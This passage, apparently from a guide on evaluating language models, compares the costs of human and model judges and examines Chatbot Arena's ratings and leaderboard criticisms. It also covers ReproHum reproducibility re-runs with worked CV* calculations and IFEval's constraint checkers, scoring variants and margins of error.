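The professionals cost the most, even though their hourly pay is less than a tenth of the oncologists', because each judgement takes so long. An evaluator can therefore save more by shortening the task than by finding cheaper raters. Even a well-paid teacher, for example, would need only a minute or two to judge an explanation of inflation written for a ten-year-old in under 100 words.

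### Model-judge prices and the gap

Model providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) puts the price of one GPT-4.1 verdict on a customer-support answer at about $0.014, made up of $0.009 for reading 3,000 tokens at $3 per million and $0.0048 for writing 400 at $12 per million. At that price, 783 comparisons would cost about $11, versus $47 at FLASK's 2023 price.

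Verdicts on single criteria can cost even less. Hisada and colleagues calculated that several commercial judges cost $0.84 to $5.86 per 1,000 criteria, at October 2026 list prices with a discount for requests that can wait. The cheapest matched the physicians' final verdicts about as well as the most expensive. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar range for language models, from $0.37 to $4.11 per 1,000 verdicts. A specialised judge called Jev cost about a cent per 1,000.

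But grading a full answer takes many such verdicts. The Japanese benchmark has about 13 criteria per case, so grading one answer costs between 1 and 8 cents. Eight cents is more than a GPT-4 query cost in 2023. Checking each criterion separately with an expensive model can cancel out the savings from lower token prices.

The cost gap between human and model judges has widened, mostly where the evaluation needs experts. In the Japanese study, 15 minutes of a physician's time cost about $18, roughly 240 to 1,650 times as much as a model judge's verdicts on one answer. Testing a new model with three answers to each of the 79 final cases would cost about $4,250 with one physician grading each answer, and between $2.60 and $18 with a model judge. The physician figure is a little high for grading alone, because the 15 minutes also included checking the criteria.

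For ordinary raters, the change is smaller and less certain. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) estimates $0.60 per item for people and about $0.017 for GPT-6 Astra, so people cost about 35 times as much, compared with 22 times in FLASK. The human figure is based on the assumption that three raters each take one minute at $12 an hour, and it excludes recruitment and training. Three of the paper's authors did the actual ratings.

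The price per verdict leaves out the cost of setting up the model judge in that study. The researchers first tried GPT-5, found that it agreed poorly with the human ratings, and then rewrote the guidelines, added examples and switched models. They needed human labels to check each attempt, so a cheap judge can still require some expensive ratings at the start.

### Volunteers instead of paid raters

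A public voting site collects judgements without paying raters. The best known, Chatbot Arena (now Arena), opened in May 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. By late 2025 the site had gathered over 3 million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena, which runs it. At FLASK's rate of $1.30 per judgement, 3 million votes would cost $3.9 million. Visitors also know what they wanted from their own prompts, unlike the raters in the InstructGPT study.

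A simple share of wins would flatter models that faced weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which every model has a single rating and the difference between two ratings gives the chance of winning. On a chess-style scale, the formula is

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. A win rate of 55% corresponds to a lead of 35 points, and 64% to a lead of 100. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A is 200 points ahead of C and should win 76% of comparisons between them, even if voters have never compared the two directly. This reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it assumes that one number can describe a model's strength. The prediction could be wrong if C is unusually good at the prompts on which A is weak.

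An evaluator who relies on such a site gives up control over the prompts. An evaluator studying whether models respect word limits has to hope that visitors set them, and even then the vote shows which answer the visitor preferred, not whether either answer met the limit. Different models also face different prompts. The evaluator cannot train the voters, and cannot ask three of them about the same pair, so there is no good way to measure inter-rater agreement. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that developers may fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

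Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) also examined data on 2 million Arena contests and 243 models in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

Choosing the highest of many scores raises the result even if all the versions of a model are equally good. Suppose 27 identical versions each receive a rating with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. Real versions differ, so any gain from private testing would be due partly to a better model and partly to luck.

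Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some companies' models much more often than others'. Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) together received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Developers can therefore train for the site's prompts and voters, though such a model may not improve as much elsewhere.

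Removing models can also distort the ratings. The site had stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, although its official list of retired models had only 47 names. A retired model's rating depends on old votes, and the prompts and opponents may have changed since then.

Singh and colleagues had a competing interest, because several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site rarely showed one of Cohere's models, but their evidence on private testing does not depend on that complaint. They recommended that the site publish every score permanently, limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time, retire open and closed models at equal rates, disclose all removals, and choose comparisons that reduce uncertainty in the ranking.

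The operators rejected some of the criticism. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they called one of the paper's claims unsupported and said they show the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve users' experience. This is a reasonable policy for a free service that needs visitors to return, but it gives the leading companies more data. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the operators tried to meet all requests for private testing within their capacity and were reviewing some of the recommendations. They disputed that submitting many versions automatically gives a company an advantage.

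Arena's operators also stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that this misses the main point, since a company can still release whichever version scored highest. How much this inflates the published rating depends on which votes count. If the site counted only votes cast after the release, a lucky score in private testing would not carry over, but the company could still have chosen the version whose style Arena's voters liked best, which may not be the one that follows instructions most reliably.

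## Re-running a human evaluation to see whether the result holds

The IFEval paper claims that human evaluation is not reproducible. Much of the evidence on this claim comes from ReproHum, a project in which labs around the world repeat published human evaluations of programs that write text. The labs publish many of the results through ReproNLP, a series of shared tasks, in which several research groups tackle the same problem and report together.

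### Finding a study that can be repeated

To find suitable studies, the project's organisers searched a leading conference and a journal for papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned human evaluation and participants (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*). They found 177 and removed 61, including papers that only discussed human evaluation and papers whose evaluations needed specialists such as doctors or more than about $2,000 in payments to raters. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 gave enough public information for a repeat, so the organisers emailed every paper's authors.

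Belz and colleagues received replies about 45 of the 116 papers (39%). Sixteen authors could not send the systems' outputs or the rating form, and eight stopped answering. Materials were most often missing because the author, usually a graduate student at the time, had moved on and nobody had kept the files. Twenty authors sent enough for a detailed analysis, but five of their papers still had gaps after more questions. That left 15 of 116, which matches the 13% of papers that Belz and colleagues describe as having low enough barriers and enough obtainable information to be repeated. The 116 exclude studies that were too expensive or too specialised to repeat, and including them would lower the figure.

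The organisers chose six experiments and found flaws in all but one. In one case, code that should have shuffled the items did not. Other problems included published figures that made systems look better or worse than they were, and results based on a preferred rater's judgements instead of an average. Some participants failed improvised attention checks and could not continue, but the researchers kept their earlier ratings.

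In *Common Flaws in NLP Evaluation Experiments*, Reiter adds cases from the same project in which raters saw the wrong texts or entered the wrong data because the form was badly designed. Reiter points out that peer reviewers rarely see the code, the rating form or the raw data, so they have little chance of catching such errors. Ordinary remedies include piloting the form and generating the paper's tables directly from the data.

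Repeating the studies exactly would copy these flaws, and correcting the flaws would change the studies. The organisers therefore dropped their plan for exact repeats and decided to standardise each study, correct it where necessary, and have two labs run the new version.

### How a re-run works

The organisers collect the original materials and pass them to the labs. Each lab plans a repeat as close to the original as possible, obtains ethical approval and sets pay by a common formula. It also fills in a datasheet with details such as the number of raters and the exact wording of the question. New raters then judge the systems' outputs, usually on one question and one dataset, because repeating whole studies would cost too much.

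Labs send their questions to the organisers and do not discuss the work with other labs, which keeps two repeats of the same study independent. According to *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025), the organisers at first tried to settle every unclear detail of the original study, but later decided that this was impossible and that a sound evaluation should give similar results despite minor differences. If a detail is still unclear, the labs now draft a solution, the organisers approve it, and both labs use it.

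A re-run uses the same outputs, so it tests the raters and the procedure, not whether the systems would produce equally good text a second time.

### Calculating CV*

Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, gives the full formula for CV*, the measure of spread among repeated scores, as

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × (s / c₄) / m

Here n is the number of scores, s is their standard deviation and m is their mean. The standard deviation of a small sample is too low on average, and dividing by c₄ corrects for this. For two scores, c₄ is 0.798 and the factor 1 + 1/(4n) is 1.125.

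In one study from the 2025 overview, raters scored the readability of questions and answers about children's stories from 1 to 5. One system averaged 4.71 in the original and 3.85 in the re-run. The first step is to subtract the scale's minimum, which gives 3.71 and 2.85. Otherwise a scale from 1 to 5 would produce a lower CV* than the same ratings on a scale from 0 to 4. The rest of the calculation is

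mean = (3.71 + 2.85) / 2 = 3.28

standard deviation = (3.71 − 2.85) / √2 = 0.608

corrected standard deviation = 0.608 / 0.798 = 0.762

CV* = 100 × 1.125 × 0.762 / 3.28 = 26.14%

With only two scores, the corrections almost cancel out, so CV* is very close to the gap between the scores as a percentage of their mean (0.86 / 3.28, or 26.2%). The organisers call a CV* of up to about 10 good, 10 to about 30 medium, and anything higher poor. They based these bands on the values in earlier re-runs, so "good" is relative to this field.

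CV* also depends on which end of the scale counts as zero. In another study, raters ranked the better of two summaries 1 and the other 2, or both 1 if they were identical. One system's average rank was 1.38 in the original study and 1.27 and 1.49 in two re-runs. Subtracting 1 gives the share of comparisons in which it came second, which was 38%, 27% and 49%. These figures have a CV* of 35.39, which is poor. In the remaining 62%, 73% and 51% of comparisons, the system came first or tied, and those figures have a CV* of 21.7, which is medium. Small differences in CV* between studies with different scales therefore mean little.

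### When scores move and rankings hold

The ranking matters more than the scores to an evaluator choosing between models. ReproNLP measures how well the ranking holds by counting how many pairs of systems come out in the same order in both studies. Two unrelated rankings would agree on about half the pairs.

The 2025 overview covers eight re-runs of six studies. The table gives the average CV* across the systems in each study. The figures for paraphrases and overall quality are based on the original and two re-runs, and the others on the original and one re-run.

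| What raters judged | Raters per re-run | Mean CV* | Pairs in the same order as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1.08 | 6 of 6 |
| Meaning preserved in paraphrases | 120 | 4.11 | 6 of 6 in both re-runs |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 25.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Meaning preserved after a change of style | 6 | 29.86 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 33.89 | 1 of 1 in one re-run, 0 of 1 in the other |
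| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 2 | 58.71 | 1 of 3 |

The rankings held completely in three of the six studies and mostly failed to hold in two, while re-runs of the sixth gave conflicting results. The IFEval paper's description is therefore too sweeping, but it isn't safe to assume that a published ranking will hold.

In the readability study, the new raters gave everything lower scores. The two systems fell from 4.71 to 3.85 and from 4.08 to 3.14, and the human-written questions and answers fell from 4.95 to 4.38. The ranking stayed the same, so an evaluator would choose the same system from either study. But if the evaluator required an average of at least 4, both systems would pass in the original study and fail in the re-run.

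The study of style changes had almost the same CV*, but its ranking did not hold. Six raters used a slider from 0 to 100 to judge whether a sentence kept its meaning after a system rewrote it in another style. The system that came first in the original, with 90.29, came last in the re-run, with 45.81. That system accounts for five of the nine pairs whose order did not hold. The other four pairs involve systems that the original raters had scored within 1.5 points of each other, so their original order was uncertain. A count of pairs gives these near-ties as much weight as the leading system's drop to last place.

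In the study of scientific definitions, two raters looked for factual errors and could check claims online. In the original study, both raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions, compared with 57%, 51% and 54% in the re-run with new raters. At least one rater found errors in 38%, 52% and 86% of the definitions in the original study, and in 78% for all three systems in the re-run. An evaluator who had only the re-run would have concluded that the systems were about equally accurate.

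Two questions in one study can also differ greatly in reproducibility, so a successful re-run of one does not show that the others would hold. Belz describes a repeat of a study that evaluated generated reactions to news headlines. The new raters largely repeated the original scores for social acceptability, with a mean CV* of 10.46, but they exactly reversed the order of the three systems on overall quality.

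Some reversals are due to chance. Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 55% of comparisons, and two labs each collect 170 independent comparisons, the median sample size in published studies. Each lab has about a 90% chance of finding A ahead, so the two agree on the winner only about 83% of the time, even if both do everything right. With 783 comparisons each, they would agree more than 99% of the time. The study of overall summary quality whose re-runs conflicted had fewer than 70 items.

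The organisers have never seen a study with an excellent CV* and a badly disrupted ranking, but it could easily happen with models of similar quality. The models in third and eighth place on Scale AI's leaderboard were 2.4 points apart. If they swapped scores in a re-run, the CV* for each would be only about 2.8 on a scale that starts at zero.

### What goes with better reproducibility

To look for patterns, Belz and colleagues collected the results for 26 criteria that labs had re-tested between 2023 and 2025. A criterion here is one question in one study, such as how fluent a set of definitions is.

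Criteria with more raters tended to have a lower CV*. Of the 14 with at least seven raters, 13 had a CV* below 23. The exception, a count of contradicted facts in basketball reports, had a CV* of 84.78, even though more than 130 people took part in each study. Three questions from one study with only three raters also had low values, at 2.83, 7.18 and 9.89.

Using more raters should help a result hold when the evaluation is re-run, because one person's harshness or misunderstanding affects an average of 120 people less than an average of two. An evaluator can still follow the advice to spend a fixed budget on more prompts by dividing those prompts among many raters.

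The evidence for offering few answer options is weaker. Of the nine criteria with a CV* below 11, seven had three options or fewer, such as "yes" and "no", but so did ten of the other 17. The two worst results came from asking raters to count contradicted facts and redundancies. Counting is tedious, but the size of the numbers may also matter, because when a text has few errors, a difference of one or two is large compared with the mean. In the same basketball study, the count of supported facts had a CV* of 11.88.

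Relative judgements, in which raters compare outputs, had an average CV* of 16.35 across 11 criteria, against 23.06 across 10 criteria for direct judgements of one output at a time. The difference comes from two high values among the direct judgements, 58.71 for factual errors in definitions and 55.52 for the informativeness of meeting summaries. Without them, the average for direct judgements would be 14.55, lower than the average for relative ones. The median was also lower for direct judgements, at about 18.2 against 20.48. The 6.7-point gap between the averages is smaller than its standard error, which would be about 7.2 even if all the criteria were independent.

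The 26 are not independent, since eight come from just two groups of authors. The averages also mix CV* values from two and three studies, which the organisers say are not directly comparable. The design features tend to occur together as well. For example, the check for factual errors had the fewest raters and one of the hardest tasks, so nobody can tell which of the two caused the poor result. ReproHum originally planned to vary such features systematically, but it could not find enough usable studies.

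Whatever these averages show, relative judgements prevent the problem seen in the readability study, where a harsh group of raters lowered all the scores. When raters pick the best and worst of four summaries, the best one earns its system a point and the worst one loses its system a point, so the scores always add up to zero. The two studies with the lowest CV* in 2025 both used scores of this kind.

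### Using model judges when re-runs disagree

Two repeats of the same study can produce very different results, as Belz and Thomson (2024) noted in *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*. In *ReproHum #0927-03* (2024), for example, a lab re-ran a fluency comparison and found that its participants were less willing than the original ones to call two texts equally fluent. The lab then tried a broader group of participants, asked the same people again later, and changed the definition of fluency. The results suggested that the original study had collected too few ratings and asked an ambiguous question.

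Such follow-up work takes more raters and more money. In *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, Huidrom and Belz (2025) tried language models as judges instead. They took three studies for which one re-run had agreed with the original and another had not. For each study, they assembled several groups of models, with one model replacing each human rater, and gave the models the raters' instructions. They then combined the models' verdicts the same way as the human ones.

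All 12 groups agreed with the original evaluation and the re-run that reached the same result. In a study of meeting summaries, the groups' scores correlated with the original raters' at 0.89 to 0.97, but their correlations with the other re-run were all close to zero. Huidrom and Belz suggest that an unusual sample of raters would not normally produce scores unrelated to anyone else's, and that a coding error may have separated the ratings from their summaries.

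A study of basketball reports was re-run twice, and one re-run gave a different result from the original. It ranked a simple template-filling system first for coherence, although the original had ranked that system last. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Ask Me Like I'm Human*, report a correlation of −0.585 between the two re-runs' coherence scores. This near-reversal could come from a bug that flipped the signs, but the new raters may also have liked the templates' plain lists of facts.

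These correlations overstate how well the model judges distinguished between the six systems. The comparison of meeting summaries also included human-written ones, which the original raters scored at 4.70, while the systems scored between 2.92 and 3.52. Any judge that rated the human summaries highest would correlate well with the original. Recalculating from the published scores without the human summaries lowers the models' correlations with the original to between 0.21 and 0.57, while the re-run that agreed with the original still correlates with it at 0.88. The models therefore helped to identify which study was the outlier, but they would have been unreliable for judging which of the six systems was better.

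The 12 groups do not provide 12 independent results either, because they drew on only eight models. If those models all favor polished prose, they will agree with one another and with any human raters who also favor it. This kind of check can show that one result is out of line with the others, but not that the majority measured the right thing.

The organisers used the method in the 2025 overview for the three studies with contradictory results. For the scientific definitions, the models' scores correlated with the original at 0.98 and with the re-run at −0.16. For the overall quality of summaries, the models' scores agreed with the original and one of the two re-runs. The study of style changes remained unresolved, because the models' ordering matched the original on 10 of 15 pairs and the re-run on 9. The organisers stress that a study whose results differ from the models' may still have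 been careful and simply had unusual raters.

The method may suit instruction following better than some other tasks. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) compared model judges with people on more than 70,000 items and found good agreement on instruction following but inconsistent results overall. It recommends checking a model judge against human ratings for each new task. Two conflicting human studies provide such ratings, but it is unclear which set the judge should match.

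### From summaries to instruction following

The re-runs covered summaries, paraphrases, definitions, simplified medical letters and similar texts. The organisers made their selection in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and none of the 26 criteria concerns an instruction-tuned chatbot answering users' prompts. The series is unlikely to cover such chatbots later, because the organisers expect the 2025 edition to be the last.

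OpenAI's comparison of two groups of raters and *HELM Instruct*'s comparison of two crowds are closer to re-running a human evaluation. But neither was done independently, so any flaw in the form or the code would have affected both groups of raters.

Among the re-runs, the study of style changes is the closest match to instruction following, because several of its systems were general language models asked to rewrite a sentence in a given style, which is a semantic constraint. But the re-run repeated only the ratings of whether the sentence kept its meaning, not the ratings of style, so it doesn't show whether the style ratings are reproducible.

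Of this evidence, the procedural failures are the most applicable to chatbot evaluations, because faulty shuffling, lost files and improvised exclusions do not depend on the kind of text raters read. Harsher or more lenient raters are also likely to shift average scores for chatbots, as they did for the questions about children's stories.

The figures for CV* and rankings carry over less well. Chatbot answers are often longer than a paraphrase or a definition, and leading models are close in quality, so their ranking should be easier to overturn. But questions about a single constraint are narrower than questions about "overall quality", which should make their ratings easier to reproduce. Raters in the constraint studies agreed well with one another, but those in each study all worked from the same guidelines. A second team might decide differently whether four examples count as a partial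 success when the prompt asked for five.

An evaluator can test whether the result holds by giving the stored answers and written guidelines to a colleague who had no part in the study and asking that person to recruit new raters. The main extra cost is a second round of ratings.

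## Writing program checks for instructions

A program check can be rerun without collecting new human ratings. Most of the work is in writing the prompts and the code. The best-known example is IFEval, a 2023 benchmark by Zhou and colleagues.

### How IFEval builds its prompts

IFEval has 25 types of verifiable constraint, which Zhou and colleagues chose because they seemed easy to check or common in real applications.

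| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable format | 6 | Use exactly four bullet points |
| Keywords | 4 | Use the word "replied" at least twice |
| Length | 4 | Write at least 400 words |
| Upper and lower case | 3 | Use only capital letters |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript starting with "P.P.S." |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request, then answer it |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
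| Language | 1 | Answer only in Korean |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

The simplest way to make a prompt is to take a request such as "write an essay" and attach a few constraints. Zhou and colleagues saw two problems with this. Random constraints can conflict, for example when one asks for five paragraphs and another for fewer than 20 words. And if every word limit has the same phrasing, a model may do well only because it handles that phrasing well. They therefore worked in four steps:

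1. Attach one to three randomly chosen constraints to each request.
2. Use a language model, guided by a few examples, to find illogical prompts, and remove them.
3. Use a language model to rephrase the remaining prompts.
4. Check and edit every prompt by hand.

The result was 541 prompts. They contain 834 constraints, according to *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), or about 1.5 per prompt.

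### One checker

In the scoring code from Google Research (2024), each prompt comes with a list of its constraint types and the arguments for each, such as "less than" and 100. A short function for each type then tests the answer. A checker for word limits could look like this in pseudocode:

```
function check_word_limit(answer, relation, limit):
    if answer contains no text:
        return FAIL
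    words = all unbroken runs of letters and digits in answer
    n = number of words
    if relation is "less than":
        return PASS if n < limit, otherwise FAIL
    if relation is "at least":
        return PASS if n >= limit, otherwise FAIL
```

For the answer about inflation and central banks, n is 24 and the function returns a pass. It counts "ten-year-old" as three words and "don't" as two, while a function that splits the text at spaces would count each as one word. An answer close to the limit could pass under one rule and fail under the other.

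The checks follow Google's code in failing any empty answer, whatever the constraint. Otherwise, a model that returned nothing would satisfy every upper word limit and every ban on commas.

### Four scores from the same answers

IFEval computes four scores from the verdicts. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts whose constraints are all met, and the instruction-level score is the share of individual constraints met ("instruction" here means a constraint). Each has a strict version, which tests the answer exactly as the model wrote it, and a loose version, which also accepts an answer that passes after small edits.

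These three made-up prompts have six constraints between them:

| Prompt | Answer | Strict passes | Loose passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain inflation in under 100 words | 24 words | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Write a poem that includes "umbrella" and has no commas | A poem that obeys both, under the line "Sure, here it is:" | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Write an email of at least 100 words, with exactly three bullet points, ending "P.S. I do like the cake" | 150 words, four bullet points, postscript partly in bold | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

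The four scores are

strict, prompt level = 1/3 = 33.3%

strict, instruction level = (1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 50.0%

loose, prompt level = 2/3 = 66.7%

loose, instruction level = (1 + 2 + 2) / 6 = 83.3%

Evaluators disagree on which of these scores to report. EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, uses the strict prompt-level score as its main result, which would be 33.3% here. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a new model, averages the two strict scores, which would give 41.7%. Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a version for the UK government's evaluation software, averages all four scores, which would give 58.3%.

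The gap is smaller for a good model but still large enough to change a ranking. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, reports all four scores for GPT-4.1, ranging from 87.8% at the strict prompt level to 93.2% at the loose instruction level.

### Why loose scoring makes different mistakes

Zhou and colleagues added the loose scores because exact matching can fail an answer that a person would accept. Their example is an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". Models often format text with Markdown, in which double asterisks make words bold, so a model might write `P.S. **I do like the cake**`. The reader sees the right words in bold, but the strict check fails the answer because of the extra asterisks.

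Loose scoring can remove an answer's asterisks, its first line (which may be "Sure, here it is:") and its last line (which may be "Hope it helps"). Applying these three edits in every combination gives eight versions of the answer, including the original. A constraint passes if any of the eight meets it.

The same edits let through answers that break a constraint. If an answer has 105 words, with ten in its first line, it passes a limit of 100 once that line is removed. Google's code also tests each constraint separately, so two constraints can pass on different versions of an answer. Suppose a prompt asks for at least 50 words and no commas, and the model writes a first line of 12 words with a comma, followed by 45 words without one. The full answer is long enough, and the answer without its first line has no commas, so both constraints pass even though none of the eight versions meets both.

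A loose score cannot be lower than the strict one, because the original answer is one of the eight versions. Zhou and colleagues recommend using it alongside the strict score.

### Scores near the ceiling

In 2023, GPT-4 passed 416 of the 541 prompts (76.89%) under strict scoring and 429 (79.30%) under loose scoring, so the edits turned 13 failures into passes. PaLM 2 S, a smaller model from Google, passed 43.07% under strict scoring and 46.95% under loose scoring.

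Frontier models now score near the ceiling on IFEval. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured 95.9% for GPT-5 with strict prompt-level scoring on a corrected copy of the benchmark. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) collected published scores of 94.0% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. Later benchmarks such as IFBench use other constraint types and leave more room for improvement.

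The scoring rules matter more when a model has few failures. Loose scoring removed about a tenth of GPT-4's failures in 2023, but more than a quarter of GPT-4.1's in the *STAIF* results. A comparison of two strong models may therefore depend partly on which one uses more bold text or opens with a polite sentence.

### Errors that repeat on every run

A program check is objective in that it always gives the same text the same verdict under the same code and arguments, but that verdict can be wrong. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that very few of their constraints are completely verifiable, because edge cases always remain.

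Dong and colleagues list 49 flawed IFEval prompts that they revised. Of these, 29 asked for all capitals or all lowercase without mentioning English, although the checker also required English. This probably did little harm, since models usually answer an English prompt in English. Five prompts contradicted the checker's arguments. One asked for the letter "o" at least six times while the checker required fewer than six, so a model that followed the prompt failed the check. Six more were impossible to satisfy, such as one that told the model to repeat a request containing commas and also to avoid commas.

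These 11 contradictory or impossible prompts make up 2% of the benchmark. That mattered little when GPT-4 failed 125 prompts, but a model that scores 96% fails only about 22. Loose scoring can accidentally mark some of the impossible prompts as passed. If the model repeats the request on the first line, the full answer passes the repetition check, and the answer without that line passes the comma check.

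A language model can help find such flaws before anyone uses the benchmark. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini each prompt and its checker's code and asked it to flag mismatches. It caught 2,997 of 3,000 cases with deliberate errors, though accidental errors may be harder to spot.

People can also check a sample of verdicts by hand. For *CAPITU* (2026), a benchmark in Brazilian Portuguese, a manual audit of 100 verdicts overturned 8 of the 47 fails, or 17%, and none of the 53 passes. One of the overturned fails was an answer with a valid connecting word that was missing from the checker's list. If a model fails 10% of its constraints and 17% of those fails are wrong, its score is about 1.7 points too low, which fits the paper's estimate of one to two points. *CAPITU* concludes that its scores are lower bounds, but with only 53 passes checked, the true rate of false passes could still be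 as high as about 5%.

*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), which tests models on up to 20 constraints at once, compared its checkers with labels from people who hadn't seen the checkers' results. This exposed a bug that counted the line opening a block of code as a short title. The researchers fixed it and rescored the stored answers without running the models again. After that, 18 of 19 checkers matched the human labels exactly, and the other wrongly failed 3 of 15 answers. Most checkers had only 15 to 31 labels, and the paper says a full audit should have 100 for each. For IFEval's 25 instruction types, that would be 2,500 labels, a one-time cost of $750 at one minute per label and $18 an hour.

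Checkers for mathematical answers have similar problems with formatting. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such programs, describes an audit that gave them correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of these answers. Others therefore need to know the configuration as well as the library to reproduce a paper's verdicts.

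### What changes between runs

Most of the variation in automated scores comes from the model's answers. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a list of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) ran IFEval at temperature 0 with a limit of 1,280 tokens per answer. *Occamy-1.0* used temperature 1.0, one answer per prompt and a limit of 32,768 tokens. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026) used temperature 0.6 and averaged over three answers. The token limit can also affect the score, because an answer cut off at 1,280 tokens may not reach the phrase it was supposed to end with.

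Dong and colleagues measured the effect of randomness by sampling ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1. Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 92.1% in a single run at temperature 0, passed all ten times on only 85.6% of prompts. For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 73.0% and 53.0%, so on at least a fifth of the prompts it passed in the single run but failed in one or more of the ten samples.

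A company can also change or withdraw a model that it hosts. *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation* had to replace the judges in several older benchmarks because OpenAI had deprecated the GPT-4 versions those benchmarks specified. If a model under test is withdrawn, later evaluators can rescore any stored answers but cannot generate new ones.

The text around the prompt also affects scores. Chat models take input in a template of special markers, and many also receive a system prompt, an instruction that sets the model's role before the user's first message. Dong and colleagues tested six system prompt settings on groups of ten similar prompts, counting a group only if the model passed all ten. Some system prompts that gave the model a persona lowered this score by up to 8.2%. Telling the model to follow instructions carefully did not raise it.

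The software that runs the model can also affect the result. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (2026) notes that these programs can differ in how they apply templates, split text into tokens and set the temperature, and that papers often don't name the one they used. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) found that changing library versions, or using vLLM, a popular program for running models quickly, changed the scores of all the models it tested, in some cases by less than 1–2% and in others by more. These tests mainly covered languages of Spain and Portugal, so the effect on IFEval could be larger or smaller.

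Finally, scores can depend on the version of the checking code. Dong and colleagues changed the letter counter, which originally accepted only a to z and so could not check a prompt that asked for four "#" symbols. A score from their corrected copy is not directly comparable with one from Google's original. Libraries can also split sentences differently. For example, a simple rule that ends a sentence at every full stop counts "Dr. Smith agreed" as two sentences instead of one.

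### The margin of error on 541 prompts

A different set of 541 prompts of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For a model that passes 90%, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 541) = 0.025

or about 2.5 points either way. The score is therefore consistent with a true pass rate of roughly 87.5% to 92.5%. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the luck in the answers but not the luck in the choice of prompts.

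An evaluator can compare two models more precisely when both answer the same prompts, because the prompts that both pass or both fail can be ignored. Suppose one model passes 498 prompts (92%) and another passes 487 (90%). If the first passes 18 prompts that the second fails, and the second passes 7 that the first fails, the difference is statistically significant, since 11 / √25 is 2.2 and the threshold is 1.96. If those counts are 26 and 15, the lead is still 11 prompts, but 11 / √41 is only 1.7, which is not significant. The published scores would be the same in both cases, so the evaluator needs the verdict on each prompt.

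Some published improvements are small by this standard. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* reports that a new training method raised a model's strict prompt-level score by 2.22 points, from 70.24%. That gain is 12 prompts, measured with one run per method, and it is smaller than the 3.9-point margin of error on a score of 70%. It would be statistically significant only if there were 37 or fewer prompts that one model passed and the other failed.

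The instruction-level score is less precise than 834 independent constraints would make it, because constraints in the same prompt share one answer. An unwanted opening line could break two of them at once. Inspect Evals therefore groups the constraints by prompt when it calculates the error.

### Checks in other languages

IFEval's prompts and checkers were written for English, and translating the prompts alone does not make them work in other languages. In *IndicIFEval*, Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) adapted them to 14 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil and Urdu. They first changed references such as "President of USA" to "Prime Minister of India". The scripts of these languages have no capital letters, so they added "Respond in English" to prompts with constraints on capital letters.

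Keywords caused more trouble, because the checker stores its own copy of each one. If software translates the prompt and the stored keyword separately, it may choose two different words, and an answer that follows the instruction will fail the check. The researchers therefore translated each keyword first, inserted it into the English prompt and then translated the whole prompt. A script confirmed that the keyword was still there. "Mom" and "mother" still became the same word in Hindi, so a prompt that required both needed a substitute. Some phrases also had to stay untranslated. For example, a prompt that bans the German word "heute" ("today") from a German answer makes no sense if "heute" is translated into Hindi.

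The checkers needed new rules for splitting text into words and sentences, so Jayakumar and colleagues used a library designed for Indic scripts. The initial preparation reduced the 541 prompts to 490. A single native speaker of each language then judged each prompt, and the number accepted ranged from 440 in Assamese to all 490 in Malayalam. Only 321 prompts were accepted in every language.

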